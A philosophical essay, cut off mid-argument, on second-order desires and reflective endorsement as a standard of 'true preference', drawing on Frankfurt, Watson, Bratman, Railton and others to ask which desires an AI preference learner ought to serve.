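# Second-order desires and reflective endorsement as the standard for true preference

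## What are second-order desires, and why would a preference learner need them?

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, and if he also wishes the craving would go away, he has a second-order desire too. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave these terms their standard meaning in 1971, in a paper about what makes someone a person. The terms now also appear in discussions of how to find out what people truly want when their behaviour is a poor guide. One proposal is to count a preference as a person's true preference only if they endorse it on reflection, that is, approve of it after considering it.

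Behaviour can be a poor guide to what people truly prefer. Three imaginary people each use the same drug on 27 days out of 30. The first hates the habit and wants to resist the craving. The second is glad of the habit and would be sorry if the craving faded. The third has never considered whether the craving is worth having. Their records of use are identical, so an observer who has only those records can't tell them apart. Perhaps on the other three days the first person resisted, the second ran out of the drug and the third was busy, but the records show only that nobody used it.

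### Preferences read off from choices

Economists speak of a "revealed preference" when they attribute a preference to someone on the evidence of choices alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice, so that economics could do without mental states altogether. The simplest version of the idea is that a person ranks X at least as high as Y if the person chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. With C(B) standing for whatever the person chooses from a set B:

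X ≽ Y if and only if, for some B, X ∈ C(B) and Y ∈ B

If the ranking holds in one direction only, the person strictly prefers X. If it holds in both, the person is indifferent.

This rule classifies all three drug users as indifferent. They have the same two options every day, using and abstaining, and each person sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, so the rule ranks each option at least as high as the other. Anyone with real data would switch to a statistical rule that treats the three days of abstaining as noise, but that rule classifies all three people as preferring to use, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

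According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not follow Samuelson all the way. Critics known as mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. They point out that people can prefer winning one lottery prize to winning another, even though they cannot choose which one they win. This objection fits the first drug user rather well, because that person would most like a day without the craving but never had that option. An observer could ask the user, but economists can treat the answer either as more behaviour (the person uttered certain words) or as a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind. How far to trust the answer depends partly on which of these it is.

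A preference learner is a system that infers what people want from their behaviour, ratings or statements. Simple examples are a video service that ranks films by what a subscriber has watched to the end and a shopping assistant that works out which groceries to reorder. People build such systems for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to forecast what people will do. A supplier who wants to know how much of the drug each person will buy next month needs little more than the 27 days. The other is to act on someone's behalf by choosing what to suggest, order or leave out. The difference between the three people matters a lot for this second purpose. A system that offers the drug at the usual hour does the second person a favour, but it helps the first person do something he is trying to stop doing.

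A learner that acts for people needs some account of which of their desires to serve, and second-order desires are an obvious place to look for one. Economists and AI researchers often call them "meta-preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the grounds on which philosophers have thought a preference can be criticized, and gives the example of an addict who prefers not to prefer smoking. The idea is attractive because the criticism comes from the addict alone.

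### Frankfurt's account of the will

The account comes from Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson reprinted next to a rival theory of his own in the anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt begins by objecting to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's use of "person" for anything that has both states of consciousness and a body, since many animals fit this description without being persons. He looks for the difference in the structure of the will. Other animals have desires and make choices, and some even seem to deliberate, but he thinks none of them wants its own desires to be different.

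A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it. In Frankfurt's broad use of the term, a person can have such a desire without feeling anything, without knowing about it, or while believing they don't have it, and can have several that conflict. A list of someone's first-order desires therefore doesn't determine what the person will do. Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would do so if the person acted. A person's will can differ from what they intend. Someone can firmly intend to stay at home and still go out because the desire to go out was stronger, and that desire was then their will.

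A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to satisfy it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats people addicted to narcotics and believes he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He therefore wants to have an actual inclination to take the drug, and not merely the sensations that go with it. But he does not want to take the drug, so giving it to him now would satisfy none of his desires. He may even arrange in advance to have no access to it if the craving comes.

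The physician has a second-order desire because he wants to want the drug, but he does not want to be moved to take it. By contrast, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that actually drives him when he sits down. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will, meaning the desire that moves one to act. The physician need not desire the drug yet, but the man must already want to concentrate, since it makes no sense to want a desire to prevail if one does not have it. Frankfurt allows for odd exceptions in a footnote, such as someone who wants to share the will of a person he admires without knowing what that person wants. A preference learner that missed the distinction would wrongly get the physician the drug because he wants to want it.

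Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions, not second-order desires in general, make someone a person. He calls a being without them a wanton. Wantons include all nonhuman animals that have desires, very young children, and perhaps some adults. A wanton can reason, plan and put off a satisfaction for the sake of a larger one, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on. Wantonness also comes in degrees, because an adult may have second-order volitions about some desires and none about others. The third drug user is probably a person in most respects who has never formed a second-order volition about this one craving.

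Frankfurt then describes three addicts, stipulating that their addictions are physiologically the same and that none of them can resist.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it as hard as he can, but he always loses. He has two conflicting first-order desires, one to take the drug and one to refrain. He also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him, which is a second-order volition. Frankfurt calls this "identification". The addict makes the desire to refrain more truly his own by siding with it, and he withdraws from the desire to take the drug. Frankfurt uses this to explain why addicts don't contradict themselves when they say that the force that makes them take the drug is not their own, even though it is plainly one of their desires.

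The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, in the same strengths, but he takes neither side, so he neither wins nor loses when one of them prevails. Frankfurt will not even call him neutral, since that would suggest he had considered both desires and found them equally acceptable.

The willing addict is delighted to be addicted. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it. His will is not free, according to Frankfurt, because the craving would move him whether or not he wanted it to. Yet he takes the drug freely, and Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for taking it, because the craving moves him to act for two reasons: he is addicted, and he wants it to move him.

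The first two cases make the learner's difficulty worse than the 30-day record suggested. The unwilling addict and the wanton addict can have all the same first-order desires, with the same strengths. A learner that knew all of these desires, as well as the behaviour in the record, could still not know that the unwilling addict is moved by a desire he does not want to be moved by. Whether any realistic body of data could supply that fact is a separate, hard problem.

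Frankfurt recognized that desires about desires can continue past the second order. People can be ambivalent about their second-order desires or deceive themselves about them, and someone whose second-order desires are in unresolved conflict may have no second-order volition. Such a person can form a third-order desire about which side to take, and then a fourth. Frankfurt calls this "humanization run wild". He argues that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to a first-order desire, which settles the matter at every higher level. Watson objected that second-order desires are only more desires, with no special authority over first-order desires, and much of the later debate starts from this objection.

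### From wanting to want to endorsing

One limit on what a preference learner can take from the account is that Frankfurt wanted to explain what a person is and what it is for the will to be free, and did not offer a theory of what is good for anyone. He says that someone with both freedom of action and freedom of the will lacks nothing in the way of freedom but may lack other good things in life, so the account does not imply that the willing addict is doing well.

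Frankfurt says more explicitly in his Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), that the unity of a free will is "purely structural." It implies nothing about what the person desires, or even about whether he cares about it. For example, someone may be perfectly willing to act on an idle wish to flick away a crumb without caring about it at all. A person who is at peace with his own motives may still suffer terribly and fail at what he attempts.

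The lectures do bring Frankfurt closer to the learner's question in one respect. He imagines a father who has a sudden desire to kill a son he loves. Frankfurt holds that this desire gives the father no reason at all to act on it, whereas many philosophers would say that simply having the desire gives him some reason, though a very weak one that his other reasons easily defeat. For Frankfurt, a desire that a person rejects as alien has no position in the order of his preferences, not even a low one. A learner built on this view would leave out the first drug user's craving rather than weigh it against the wish to be rid of it. Frankfurt's claim is strong, but it still concerns what a person has reason to do given what he accepts in himself, which is not the same as what would make his life go well.

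The other limit is in a footnote to the 1971 paper, where Frankfurt writes that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions and may give no serious thought to what is at stake. The volitions need not express a moral view. They are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and Frankfurt places no restriction on the basis for them, "if any". People also don't have to form them deliberately. Some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought or struggle, and Frankfurt still counts their wills as conforming to their second-order volitions.

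The later lectures loosen the requirement further. Frankfurt says a person can take responsibility for a desire by accepting it, whether with approval or "in weary resignation". Suppose the first drug user stops fighting his habit after ten years and makes peace with it because fighting never worked. On this view, he may now have accepted the craving as his own, though few people would say he endorses it. The lectures also describe identification with the contents of one's own mind as largely the default, which people mostly do not notice. This makes the third user, who has never taken a side on his craving, hard to classify. Under the 1971 definitions he is wanton with respect to it, but under the account in the lectures he may have accepted it by default because he never objected.

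"Endorsed on reflection" is a stronger condition than "wanted at the second order". It requires that the person has considered the desire and approved of it, or would approve of it if he considered it. Neither a passing whim about one's own desires nor giving up meets this requirement. Actual endorsement must have happened at some point in the person's life, and for the third drug user it has not. Hypothetical endorsement is a claim about what the person would conclude if he went through a process of thinking, so someone has to specify that process.

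The choice of standard determines what a learner should do for the three people. If it aims at what they do, it will supply the drug to all of them. If it aims at what they want to want, it will help the first to stop and the second to carry on, but it will have no guidance for the third. If it aims at what they would approve of after thinking, it may get an answer for the third, but its answers for the other two may no longer hold. The second person might stop being glad of the habit after examining it carefully, and the first might find that their hatred of it was shame they had picked up from others.

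## Why should a desire about a desire speak for the person?

A learner that helps the drug user who hates his habit needs a reason to side with the hatred over the craving. On Frankfurt's account, the reason is the man's second-order volition against the craving. But in the 1971 paper, the only clear difference between the volition and the craving is that the volition is about the craving, and it isn't obvious why that should give it any authority. Watson (1975) argued in *Free Agency* that a desire gains no authority from being about another desire.

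### More contenders

Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires too. Suppose a smoker says after dinner that she wishes she did not want cigarettes. An hour later she says she would like to be the kind of woman who wants them and doesn't worry. These second-order desires conflict, and their level cannot rank them because it is the same. She may not care which one wins, just as the wanton addict does not care whether his craving wins. Watson says that because second-order volitions are themselves desires, adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders".

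Going up another level does not help, because if she forms a third-order desire that the first wish should prevail, the same question comes up about that desire. If the series never ends, no desire ever gets its authority. If it does end, it ends at a desire that no higher desire supports. If that last desire has authority simply because of its level, the argument has assumed what it set out to show. If it has authority for some other reason, orders of desire are not the explanation.

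Frankfurt had seen the difficulty and replied that a decisive commitment ends the series. Watson thinks this reply either is lame or abandons the appeal to higher-order desires. If "decisive" means only that the person refuses to go up another level, the stopping point is arbitrary, since the smoker could refuse just as firmly after her first wish as after her second. If the commitment does more than stop the series, then the commitment is what makes a desire hers, and a commitment is not a higher-order desire. It need not even be about her desires, since she can commit herself to not smoking tonight.

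The charge of arbitrariness is the easier part of Watson's objection to answer, because a person might have a good reason for stopping at a particular level of desire, and Frankfurt later tried to supply one. But such a reason would have to be something other than another desire, so Watson's main point still holds. A learner therefore can't favour a statement merely because it has the form "I wish I didn't want this."

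### What a person values

If we measure the strength of a desire by whether it leads to action, people always do what they most strongly want. Watson argues that they can still act against themselves by failing to do what they "most want", because the phrase can mean either the object of their strongest desire or what they value most.

He takes the distinction from Plato and explains it with elementary decision theory. An agent gives each possible outcome o a value v(o), estimates how likely each outcome is if they perform action a, and ranks the actions by the total:

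V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · v(o)

On Hume's view, reason estimates the probabilities and calculates the total, but does not set the initial values. On Plato's view, reason also sets the values, by judging what is good and how good it is. A person may then desire an outcome that he judges to have no value. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Injuring his opponent has no positive value for him, not even a small one outweighed by the value of restraint. More commonly, a person does value what he desires, but the desire is out of proportion to the value.

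Watson distinguishes a person's valuational system, the considerations that produce his all-things-considered judgements about what to do, from his motivational system, the considerations that actually move him. The two must overlap a great deal, since a person who never felt inclined to act on some supposed value would give others good reason to doubt that he held it. When the two systems conflict, his own will gets in his way. His values are the ends and principles that he would say, when calm and undeceived, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Watson admits that it is "something of a fiction" to credit most people with anything so articulate.

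For Watson, whether a desire reflects a person's values depends on its source rather than its object. Someone may want to eat out of hunger, for nourishment or because eating is pleasant. Desires that don't reflect a person's values need not be bodily. A woman brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may still shrink from it when she sees no justification for staying married. Her aversion comes from her upbringing rather than her values, even if she expresses it by saying that divorce is wicked. Conversely, many people value their appetites, and would think they had lost something if tasteless capsules met all their needs for food. A learner following Watson therefore could not assume that moral language expresses a person's values or that cravings do not.

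Watson also thinks that Frankfurt has the order of events wrong. Frankfurt's agent starts with certain desires and asks which of them he wants to be moved by, whereas Watson's agent asks which course of action is most worth pursuing, and often settles on one he had no previous desire for. Someone offered a job in another city, for example, asks whether the move is worth making, and comes to want to move when she decides that it is. She then wants that desire to prevail over her reluctance, which is a second-order volition, but her reasons for it are simply her reasons for moving. Both desires get their standing from her earlier judgement that the move is worth making.

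Greenspan, a philosopher and former smoker, remembers feeling conflicted about smoking, because of its ill effects, but not about being a smoker as such. If she could have stopped smoking just as easily while still wanting cigarettes, that would have been enough for her. A learner that asked only whether she wanted to be rid of the desire would have missed what she cared about.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, also puts judgement ahead of approval. He thinks that most desires involve something's seeming to be a reason. He imagines a teacher who wants to keep a pupil out of the leading role in the school play because her father, a rival he hates, would enjoy seeing her in it. The teacher judges that this is no reason, yet the father's pleasure keeps striking him as one. His judgement contradicts the desire in a way that a mere wish to be without the desire would not.

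On Watson's account, a learner would ask people what they think is worth doing, and would choose carefully when to ask. Watson warns that some desires colour judgement while they last, so that a person calls the drug worthwhile only when he craves it and later regrets saying so. Answers that last only as long as the craving should count for less. This rule favours calm answers over excited ones, a result Watson gets by building calmness into his definition of a value.

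Watson's account has two weak points. First, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he later acknowledged that people may freely do things they do not think best because those things are fun or thrilling. A learner that served only considered judgements would ignore pleasures the person has no objection to. Second, Watson's question about second-order desires, why they should speak for the person, also applies to values. He answers that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of her other values, and that if she rejected all of them at once she would have no standpoint left. This shows that she must have some values, but not that a particular value, such as one she absorbed from her parents, is more her own than a desire she has had all her life.

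### Decision and satisfaction

As Rostbøll recounts in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004), Frankfurt came to agree that a desire does not gain authority simply by being of a higher order. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he turned to the idea of a decision and compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the result, check the check, and so on. At some point he accepts the answer without reservation because he believes that further accurate checks would confirm it, so stopping there isn't arbitrary. Similarly, a person may decide in favour of a desire, believing that more reflection would not change his mind. He is wholehearted if no conflict remains among his higher-order volitions.

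Scanlon distinguishes two results such decisions can have. Sometimes two desires compete for priority, as when someone wants both to swim and to read before lunch, and the decision ranks them. In deeper conflicts, the person excludes one desire altogether "as an outlaw". The drug user who hates his habit would be making this second kind of decision.

Holton (2009), in *Identification*, a handout for a course on moral psychology, doubts that decisions can do all this. A person can surely take a side while suspecting that he may change his mind later. Decisions also don't guarantee a united will. Suppose someone decides for desire A over B, for B over C, and for C over A, and permanently rejects whichever desire loses. If he compares A with B first, he rejects B, then A, and C survives. If he starts with B and C, A survives, and if he starts with C and A, B survives. His supposedly true desire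 depends on the order in which he compares them. The comparison with arithmetic makes this problem easy to miss, because a sum has a correct answer that repeated checks can agree on.

A learner that adopted the 1987 account would look for resolutions and promises, and for signs that the person expects to stand by them. But people also make decisions they don't identify with. Rostbøll, citing the philosopher Michael Bratman, considers this the account's main weakness. A smoker might set a date for quitting because her husband has asked her every week for a year, and never feel that the resolution is hers.

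In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt replaced decision with satisfaction. The person must be satisfied with her higher-order desire, which means "simply having no interest in making changes". This stops the regress because a lack of interest in change isn't a further attitude. If satisfaction instead required her to approve of the desire, one could ask whether she also approved of that approval.

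Rostbøll objects that this solution makes the satisfied person look very like the wanton. Frankfurt can answer that she at least has a higher-order desire, whereas the wanton has none, but her ease with that desire may be something that merely happened to her. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister reports a related worry from Bratman and the philosopher David Velleman, who point out that second-order volitions can come from depression or ennui. A depressed person may have no interest in changing anything. A learner that looked for satisfaction would look for the absence of complaints and of attempts to quit. That absence is easy to observe, but it can result from exhaustion as well as contentment.

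### Policies for deliberation

Bratman thinks Watson is right about hierarchies that consist only of desires, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Structures of Agency*, a collection of Bratman's essays. His own account keeps the idea of levels but replaces the second-order desire with a "self-governing policy", a standing intention about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. A smoker might have a policy of not counting a craving as a reason to leave the dinner table. She still feels the craving but gives it no weight when deciding whether to leave. For the policy to represent where she stands, it must also not conflict with her other self-governing policies.

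Bratman argues that policies have an authority that desires lack because of what plans do for people. An intention formed on Monday settles what to do on Thursday and lets the person arrange Tuesday and Wednesday around it. Many philosophers, following John Locke, hold that someone remains the same person over time because psychological links of this sort connect the earlier and later parts of a life. Policies create and maintain many of these links, so there is good reason to count them as part of who the person is. Bratman says such attitudes "speak for" the agent, a phrase that Metapsychology's review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* quotes from his later work. He also requires that they form a fairly coherent practical standpoint.

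This account is the most useful for a preference learner, because policies show in behavior over weeks and months. The learner would check whether the smoker consistently allows for her craving when she plans, but it would still have to interpret those plans. Killmister describes Sally, who is afraid of flying and drives to her holidays even though she knows that flying is safer. She may drive only to spare herself the distress, as someone with a bad knee avoids stairs, or she may regard the fear as a guide to the sort of life she should lead. Her holiday plans are the same either way, but Bratman counts only the second attitude as endorsement of the relevant kind.

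Killmister's main objection concerns people who give a desire a role in deliberation while thinking it unreasonable. Her leading example is Isaac, the character Woody Allen plays in *Manhattan*. On her reading, he thinks his desire for a seventeen-year-old girl is unreasonable, but he also treats the fact that it is so typical of him as a further reason to pursue her. Bratman's test seems to count him as fully self-governing, which leaves out that he finds fault with his own motive. Killmister proposes to ask separately whether the person thinks the attitude reasonable and whether he thinks he has reason to act on it. If a learner asked Isaac only whether he endorsed the desire, he could sincerely answer either yes or no.

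Basing a policy's authority on continuity over time also favours old policies over new ones. If a woman decided last night that she has had enough of her career, her twenty years of planning count against that decision. Bratman can reply that she has adopted a new policy, but that policy has not yet organized her life, which was supposed to be the source of its authority.

### Endorsement that someone else installed

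The accounts so far depend only on the person's present state of mind. Suppose the drug user who is glad of his habit used to hate it, and a hypnotist made him glad of it in a session he has forgotten. He now has a second-order volition in favour of the craving. He has no wish to change, believes further thought would not change his mind, and plans his weeks around the drug. If the hypnotist was thorough, the man also judges in his calmest moments that the drug is part of a good life. He then satisfies every version of Frankfurt's conditions, as well as Bratman's and Watson's.

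Watson raises the problem in his introduction to *Free Will*, where he asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like their place in life, might have effective second-order volitions. He concedes in a footnote that the problem applies equally to his own theory. So it arises whichever attitude has authority, because anyone with enough control over a person's mind can produce that attitude. That could include a system that learns a person's preferences while influencing them.

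One response adds a condition on how the person came to have the desire or the endorsement. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls such theories "procedural", in contrast to "structural" ones such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, and lists John Christman and Alfred Mele among their defenders. As Killmister summarizes Christman's view, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she would not feel alienated from it after learning where it came from. A learner could apply this test by telling the drug user about the hypnotist, and would conclude that the gladness was not his own if he were horrified.

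Mele gives more weight to how a person acquired her values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he describes Ann, who became devoted to philosophy through years of her own effort, and Beth, who is equally gifted but cares more about other things. Their dean has Beth brainwashed without her knowledge, and she wakes up with Ann's values and the same attitudes towards her work. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life.

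Both conditions give the right answer in the hypnosis case, but both have problems. Feeling alienated is itself an attitude, and a careful hypnotist could make the man feel amused instead when he learns the truth. Christman therefore also has to require that nothing has interfered with the man's reflection, which means specifying which influences count as interference. Mele has to separate brainwashing from ordinary upbringing, which also gives people values before they can assess them. A child whose parents took her to concerts every week did not choose to love music. Some cases are clear, but advertising, religious schooling and a domineering spouse are hard to classify. A learner would also need evidence about how the person's desires developed, perhaps from years before it had any contact with him.

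For some purposes, such as assessing a person morally, the history of an attitude may not even be relevant. Scanlon imagines a neuroscientist who stimulates a man's brain and makes him hate certain people for a moment. Nobody would hold that against him. But if the change lasts, so that he is angry whenever he hears that things are going well for them, Scanlon thinks the man has become morally worse, just as if the hatred had come from some bitter disappointment. He thinks this is true even if the man judges on reflection that his hatred is unjustified.

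### Huckleberry Finn

If an attitude that a person condemns can still reveal what he is like, it may not need his endorsement to be his. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make this point in "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999) with an example from Mark Twain. Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, as he has been taught, that helping Jim is robbing Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. But when he meets two armed men looking for runaways, he can't bring himself to turn Jim in. He lies to protect him and afterwards reproaches himself for his weakness.

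On Watson's theory, Huck's valuational system favors reporting Jim, and his sympathy gets in the way. If Huck also wanted his conscience to win, Frankfurt would have to treat the sympathy as a force outside him. Yet most readers think Huck's lie to protect Jim shows him at his best and deserves credit. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that an action can express a person without the backing of his judgement. They look instead at how well the motives behind it are integrated with the rest of his personality. Huck's friendship with Jim is a large part of who he is by then, so they can give him credit for acting on it.

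Frankfurt can partly defend himself. Second-order volitions need not express a moral view, and Huck may be content to act out of friendship while believing that it is wrong. After the episode he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. But this defence doesn't help Watson, whose theory does rest on judgement. It also depends on the details of the novel, and would not work for a more earnest boy who wants with all his heart to obey his conscience but lies to the men anyway.

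A better reply grants that the sympathy belongs to Huck but denies that he governed himself when he acted on it. Scanlon does not discuss Huck, but one of his examples supports separating these two points. A man believes that his wife's feelings matter but doesn't think of them spontaneously when he makes plans, so he has trained himself to stop and consider them. She may be grateful for this effort to govern himself and still wish it were unnecessary, because his unreflective reactions are also part of what he is like, and she has good reason to care about them. Defenders of Watson and Bratman can say that their theories were about self-government all along.

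This reply seems right, but it requires anyone who uses endorsement as a test of true preference to concede that an unendorsed motive can express a person better than an endorsed one. A learner that served only the preferences Huck actually endorsed would have helped him report Jim. One could say that Huck would have endorsed his sympathy if he had thought more clearly about what he had been taught, but that is a claim about hypothetical, not actual, endorsement.

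### Responsibility, autonomy and welfare

People who ask whether a desire is truly a person's own may want to know whether he deserves praise or blame for acting on it, whether he governs himself when he does so, or whether satisfying it would make his life go better. Scanlon finds that Frankfurt's emphasis shifted over twenty-five years from the conditions for moral appraisal to an ideal of psychic health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* traces the appeal of autonomy to similar concerns, since people want to be accountable for what they do and do not want to be in conflict with themselves.

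Greenspan distinguishes responsibility from autonomy by comparing two ways she might smoke while writing a paper. In one, she has resolved not to smoke but gives in because she can't concentrate. In the other, she decides beforehand to smoke until the paper is finished and then try to quit. She acts more autonomously when she plans it, but she thinks she would be responsible either way, for example for harm to a fetus. Whether finishing the paper was worth the damage to her own health is a separate question about her welfare.

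The three questions also have different answers for the hypnotized drug user. If Scanlon is right about lasting changes, others may judge the man by the attitudes he now has. Mele would deny that the man is autonomous with respect to those attitudes. The man may be happier than when he fought the craving every day, or he may be ruining his health.

A preference learner has to distinguish autonomy from welfare, though it rarely has to decide whether anyone is to blame. If it reminds a man who hates his drug habit that he resolved to stop, it acts on his authority and doesn't need to know whether he would be happier sober. But if, to protect his health, it withholds the drug from a man who is glad of his habit, it acts on a judgement about his welfare and can't claim his endorsement.

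## What does "endorsed on reflection" require?

Philosophers disagree about what kind of reflection hypothetical endorsement requires. Some would only correct a person's false beliefs before asking what she endorses, while others would give her complete knowledge of her own life, or even a better character. The choice of standard can change whether she would endorse a given desire.

### One smoker, five standards

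Nora is forty-six and smokes twenty cigarettes a day. She has thought about it and says she is glad to be a smoker. She buys "light" cigarettes, which she believes do her little harm. Her father died of lung cancer at fifty, and she avoids thinking about that. She has cut down to three a day several times, and each time she went back to twenty within a month. She envies a friend who smokes one cigarette at a party and then forgets about smoking until the next party.

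The least demanding standard is what Nora approves of now. A learner using it would keep her supplied with light cigarettes. The learner only has to ask her, and she can correct any misunderstanding. But her approval rests on the mistaken belief that light cigarettes are safer than ordinary ones, when they are about as dangerous.

A slightly stronger standard corrects such mistakes first. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot without consciousness. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the philosopher Bernard Williams required little more than this in his account of reasons for action, in which the person must have no false beliefs but need not know everything. When Nora learns the truth about light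 cigarettes, she wishes she had never wanted them and resolves to stop. By this standard, the learner should help her quit.

Her horror may be out of proportion, though, since the news has mostly reminded her of her father. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asks which desires would remain after a more thorough treatment he calls "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person confronts a desire with the relevant information, vividly and repeatedly. The therapist offers no praise, blame or advice. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Brandt counts a desire as irrational if it would not survive the person keeping the established facts clearly and repeatedly in mind. Loeb (1995) describes the test as the fullest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic.

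Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is considering a job in Los Angeles. He would prefer the job if the thought of leaving Harvard did not appal him. Cognitive psychotherapy might well extinguish that aversion, so Brandt would have him ask what he would prefer without the aversion. Suppose the same treatment reduces Nora's fear to what the actual risks warrant. She now thinks that smoking twenty cigarettes a day is foolish, but that three a day is worth the risk for the pleasure of smoking after meals.

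Brandt's test is whether a desire survives, and a desire can survive without the person's approval. Nicotine may sustain a craving however often a smoker thinks clearly about lung disease. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict could then pass the test even though he hates it. Conversely, the professor's attachment to Harvard might fade simply because he has gone over the same facts forty times, which would not show that he was wrong to feel it.

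Peter Railton's 1986 standard makes a fully informed version of Nora her adviser. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the passage in which he imagines turning an actual person A into A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because a fully informed Nora has no use for a lung scan when she already knows what it would reveal. If her wants for herself determined what is good for the actual Nora, the scan would do the actual Nora no good, which is absurd.

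Nora's informed counterpart knows that Nora can't keep to three cigarettes a day, so she wants Nora to want none at all. She may even want Nora to stay excessively frightened of cigarettes, because the fear would help her, although cognitive psychotherapy would have removed it. The counterpart's advice can be good even though Nora, as she is, would not approve of it.

Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts and points out that they need a further restriction, because a person's good does not include everything she would want herself to want if fully informed. For example, Nora's counterpart might want her to spend her evenings caring for a dying neighbour, for the neighbour's sake.

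The most ambitious standard is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed in 2004 as the goal for a very powerful AI. The system would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", and would act where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky meant it for humanity as a whole, so applying it to one person leaves out the requirement of agreement with others. It still adds to Railton's standard by changing Nora's character as well as her knowledge, based on how she wishes she were. Nora wishes she were like her friend, and with her friend's self-control she would enjoy an occasional cigarette and see no reason to give it up.

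It is less clear what this wish means for the actual Nora. If a system left a packet on her table because her better self would like one cigarette, she would finish the packet that evening. A more sensible system would go by what the better Nora would want for the actual one, and might look for a treatment that made her more like her friend. This returns to Railton's question about the person's actual circumstances. Letting her present wishes guide the change is also risky, since they may be mistaken too. For example, a man who wishes he had fewer doubts about the sect he grew up in would become someone who doubts it even less.

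As the standards become more demanding, the number of cigarettes Nora endorses goes from twenty a day to none, up to three, back to none, and finally to one at a party. More idealisation can therefore change the answer, not just make it more precise. Different idealised versions of Nora might also disagree with one another.

### Harsanyi's true preferences and Lewis's second-order desires

The economist John Harsanyi used the phrase "true preferences" in the 1970s for the preferences a person would have if he had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. This standard goes beyond correcting errors, because it also supplies facts the person never thought about. It is similar to Brandt's but doesn't require repeated exposure to the facts, and it calms the person without otherwise changing his character. Harsanyi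 would go by what Nora prefers when she knows the risks, has slept well and isn't craving a cigarette.

Economists still use a similar method. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* examines how behavioural economists respond to evidence that people's choices are inconsistent. Standard economics judges policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences, but inconsistent choices do not reveal a single set of preferences to satisfy. "Purification" is the attempt to recover one by correcting for failures of rational choice. As the title suggests, this can amount to assuming that a consistent chooser exists inside the inconsistent one. Nora, for example, might not have a definite opinion about how much to smoke even after correcting for her nerves, habits and forgetfulness.

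The philosopher David Lewis made the connection with second-order desires explicit. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, where to value a thing is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires his euphoria but wants to be rid of that desire does not value the euphoria. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Sobel notes that this requires perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth.

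Lewis's conditions therefore require less than Railton's complete information, but more than the correction of errors. Lewis also differs from Harsanyi over what to ask the person once those conditions are met. Harsanyi would ask an informed Nora whether she prefers to smoke. Lewis would have her imagine in detail a life with cigarettes and a life without them, and then ask whether she wants to want cigarettes. She could answer yes to Harsanyi's question and no to Lewis's. So how far to idealise a person and which of her attitudes to consult are separate decisions.

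Lewis needs a reason for consulting the second-order attitude. Sobel reports that Michael Smith raised this difficulty for theories that derive reasons from desires. Such theories have no evident reason to prefer a second-order desire to whichever desire is stronger. Watson made the same complaint about Frankfurt, and imagining the options more vividly does not answer it.

### Parfit's addictive drug

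An alternative to using second-order desires is to count all desires, weighted by their strength. On such a theory, what is best for Nora is whatever most satisfies her desires over her whole life. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls such theories "Summative" and gives a counterexample.

He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You don't need to worry about this, because he gives you all the drug you will ever need. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and you spend the rest of each day as you do now.

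You would presumably refuse this offer, and regret the addiction if he injected you anyway. But these wishes might be fairly weak, because all you suffer is dislike of being addicted to anything and the nuisance of carrying supplies. With s(d) standing for the strength of a desire d, the Summative theory calculates:

value of a life = Σ s(d) over satisfied desires − Σ s(d) over unsatisfied desires

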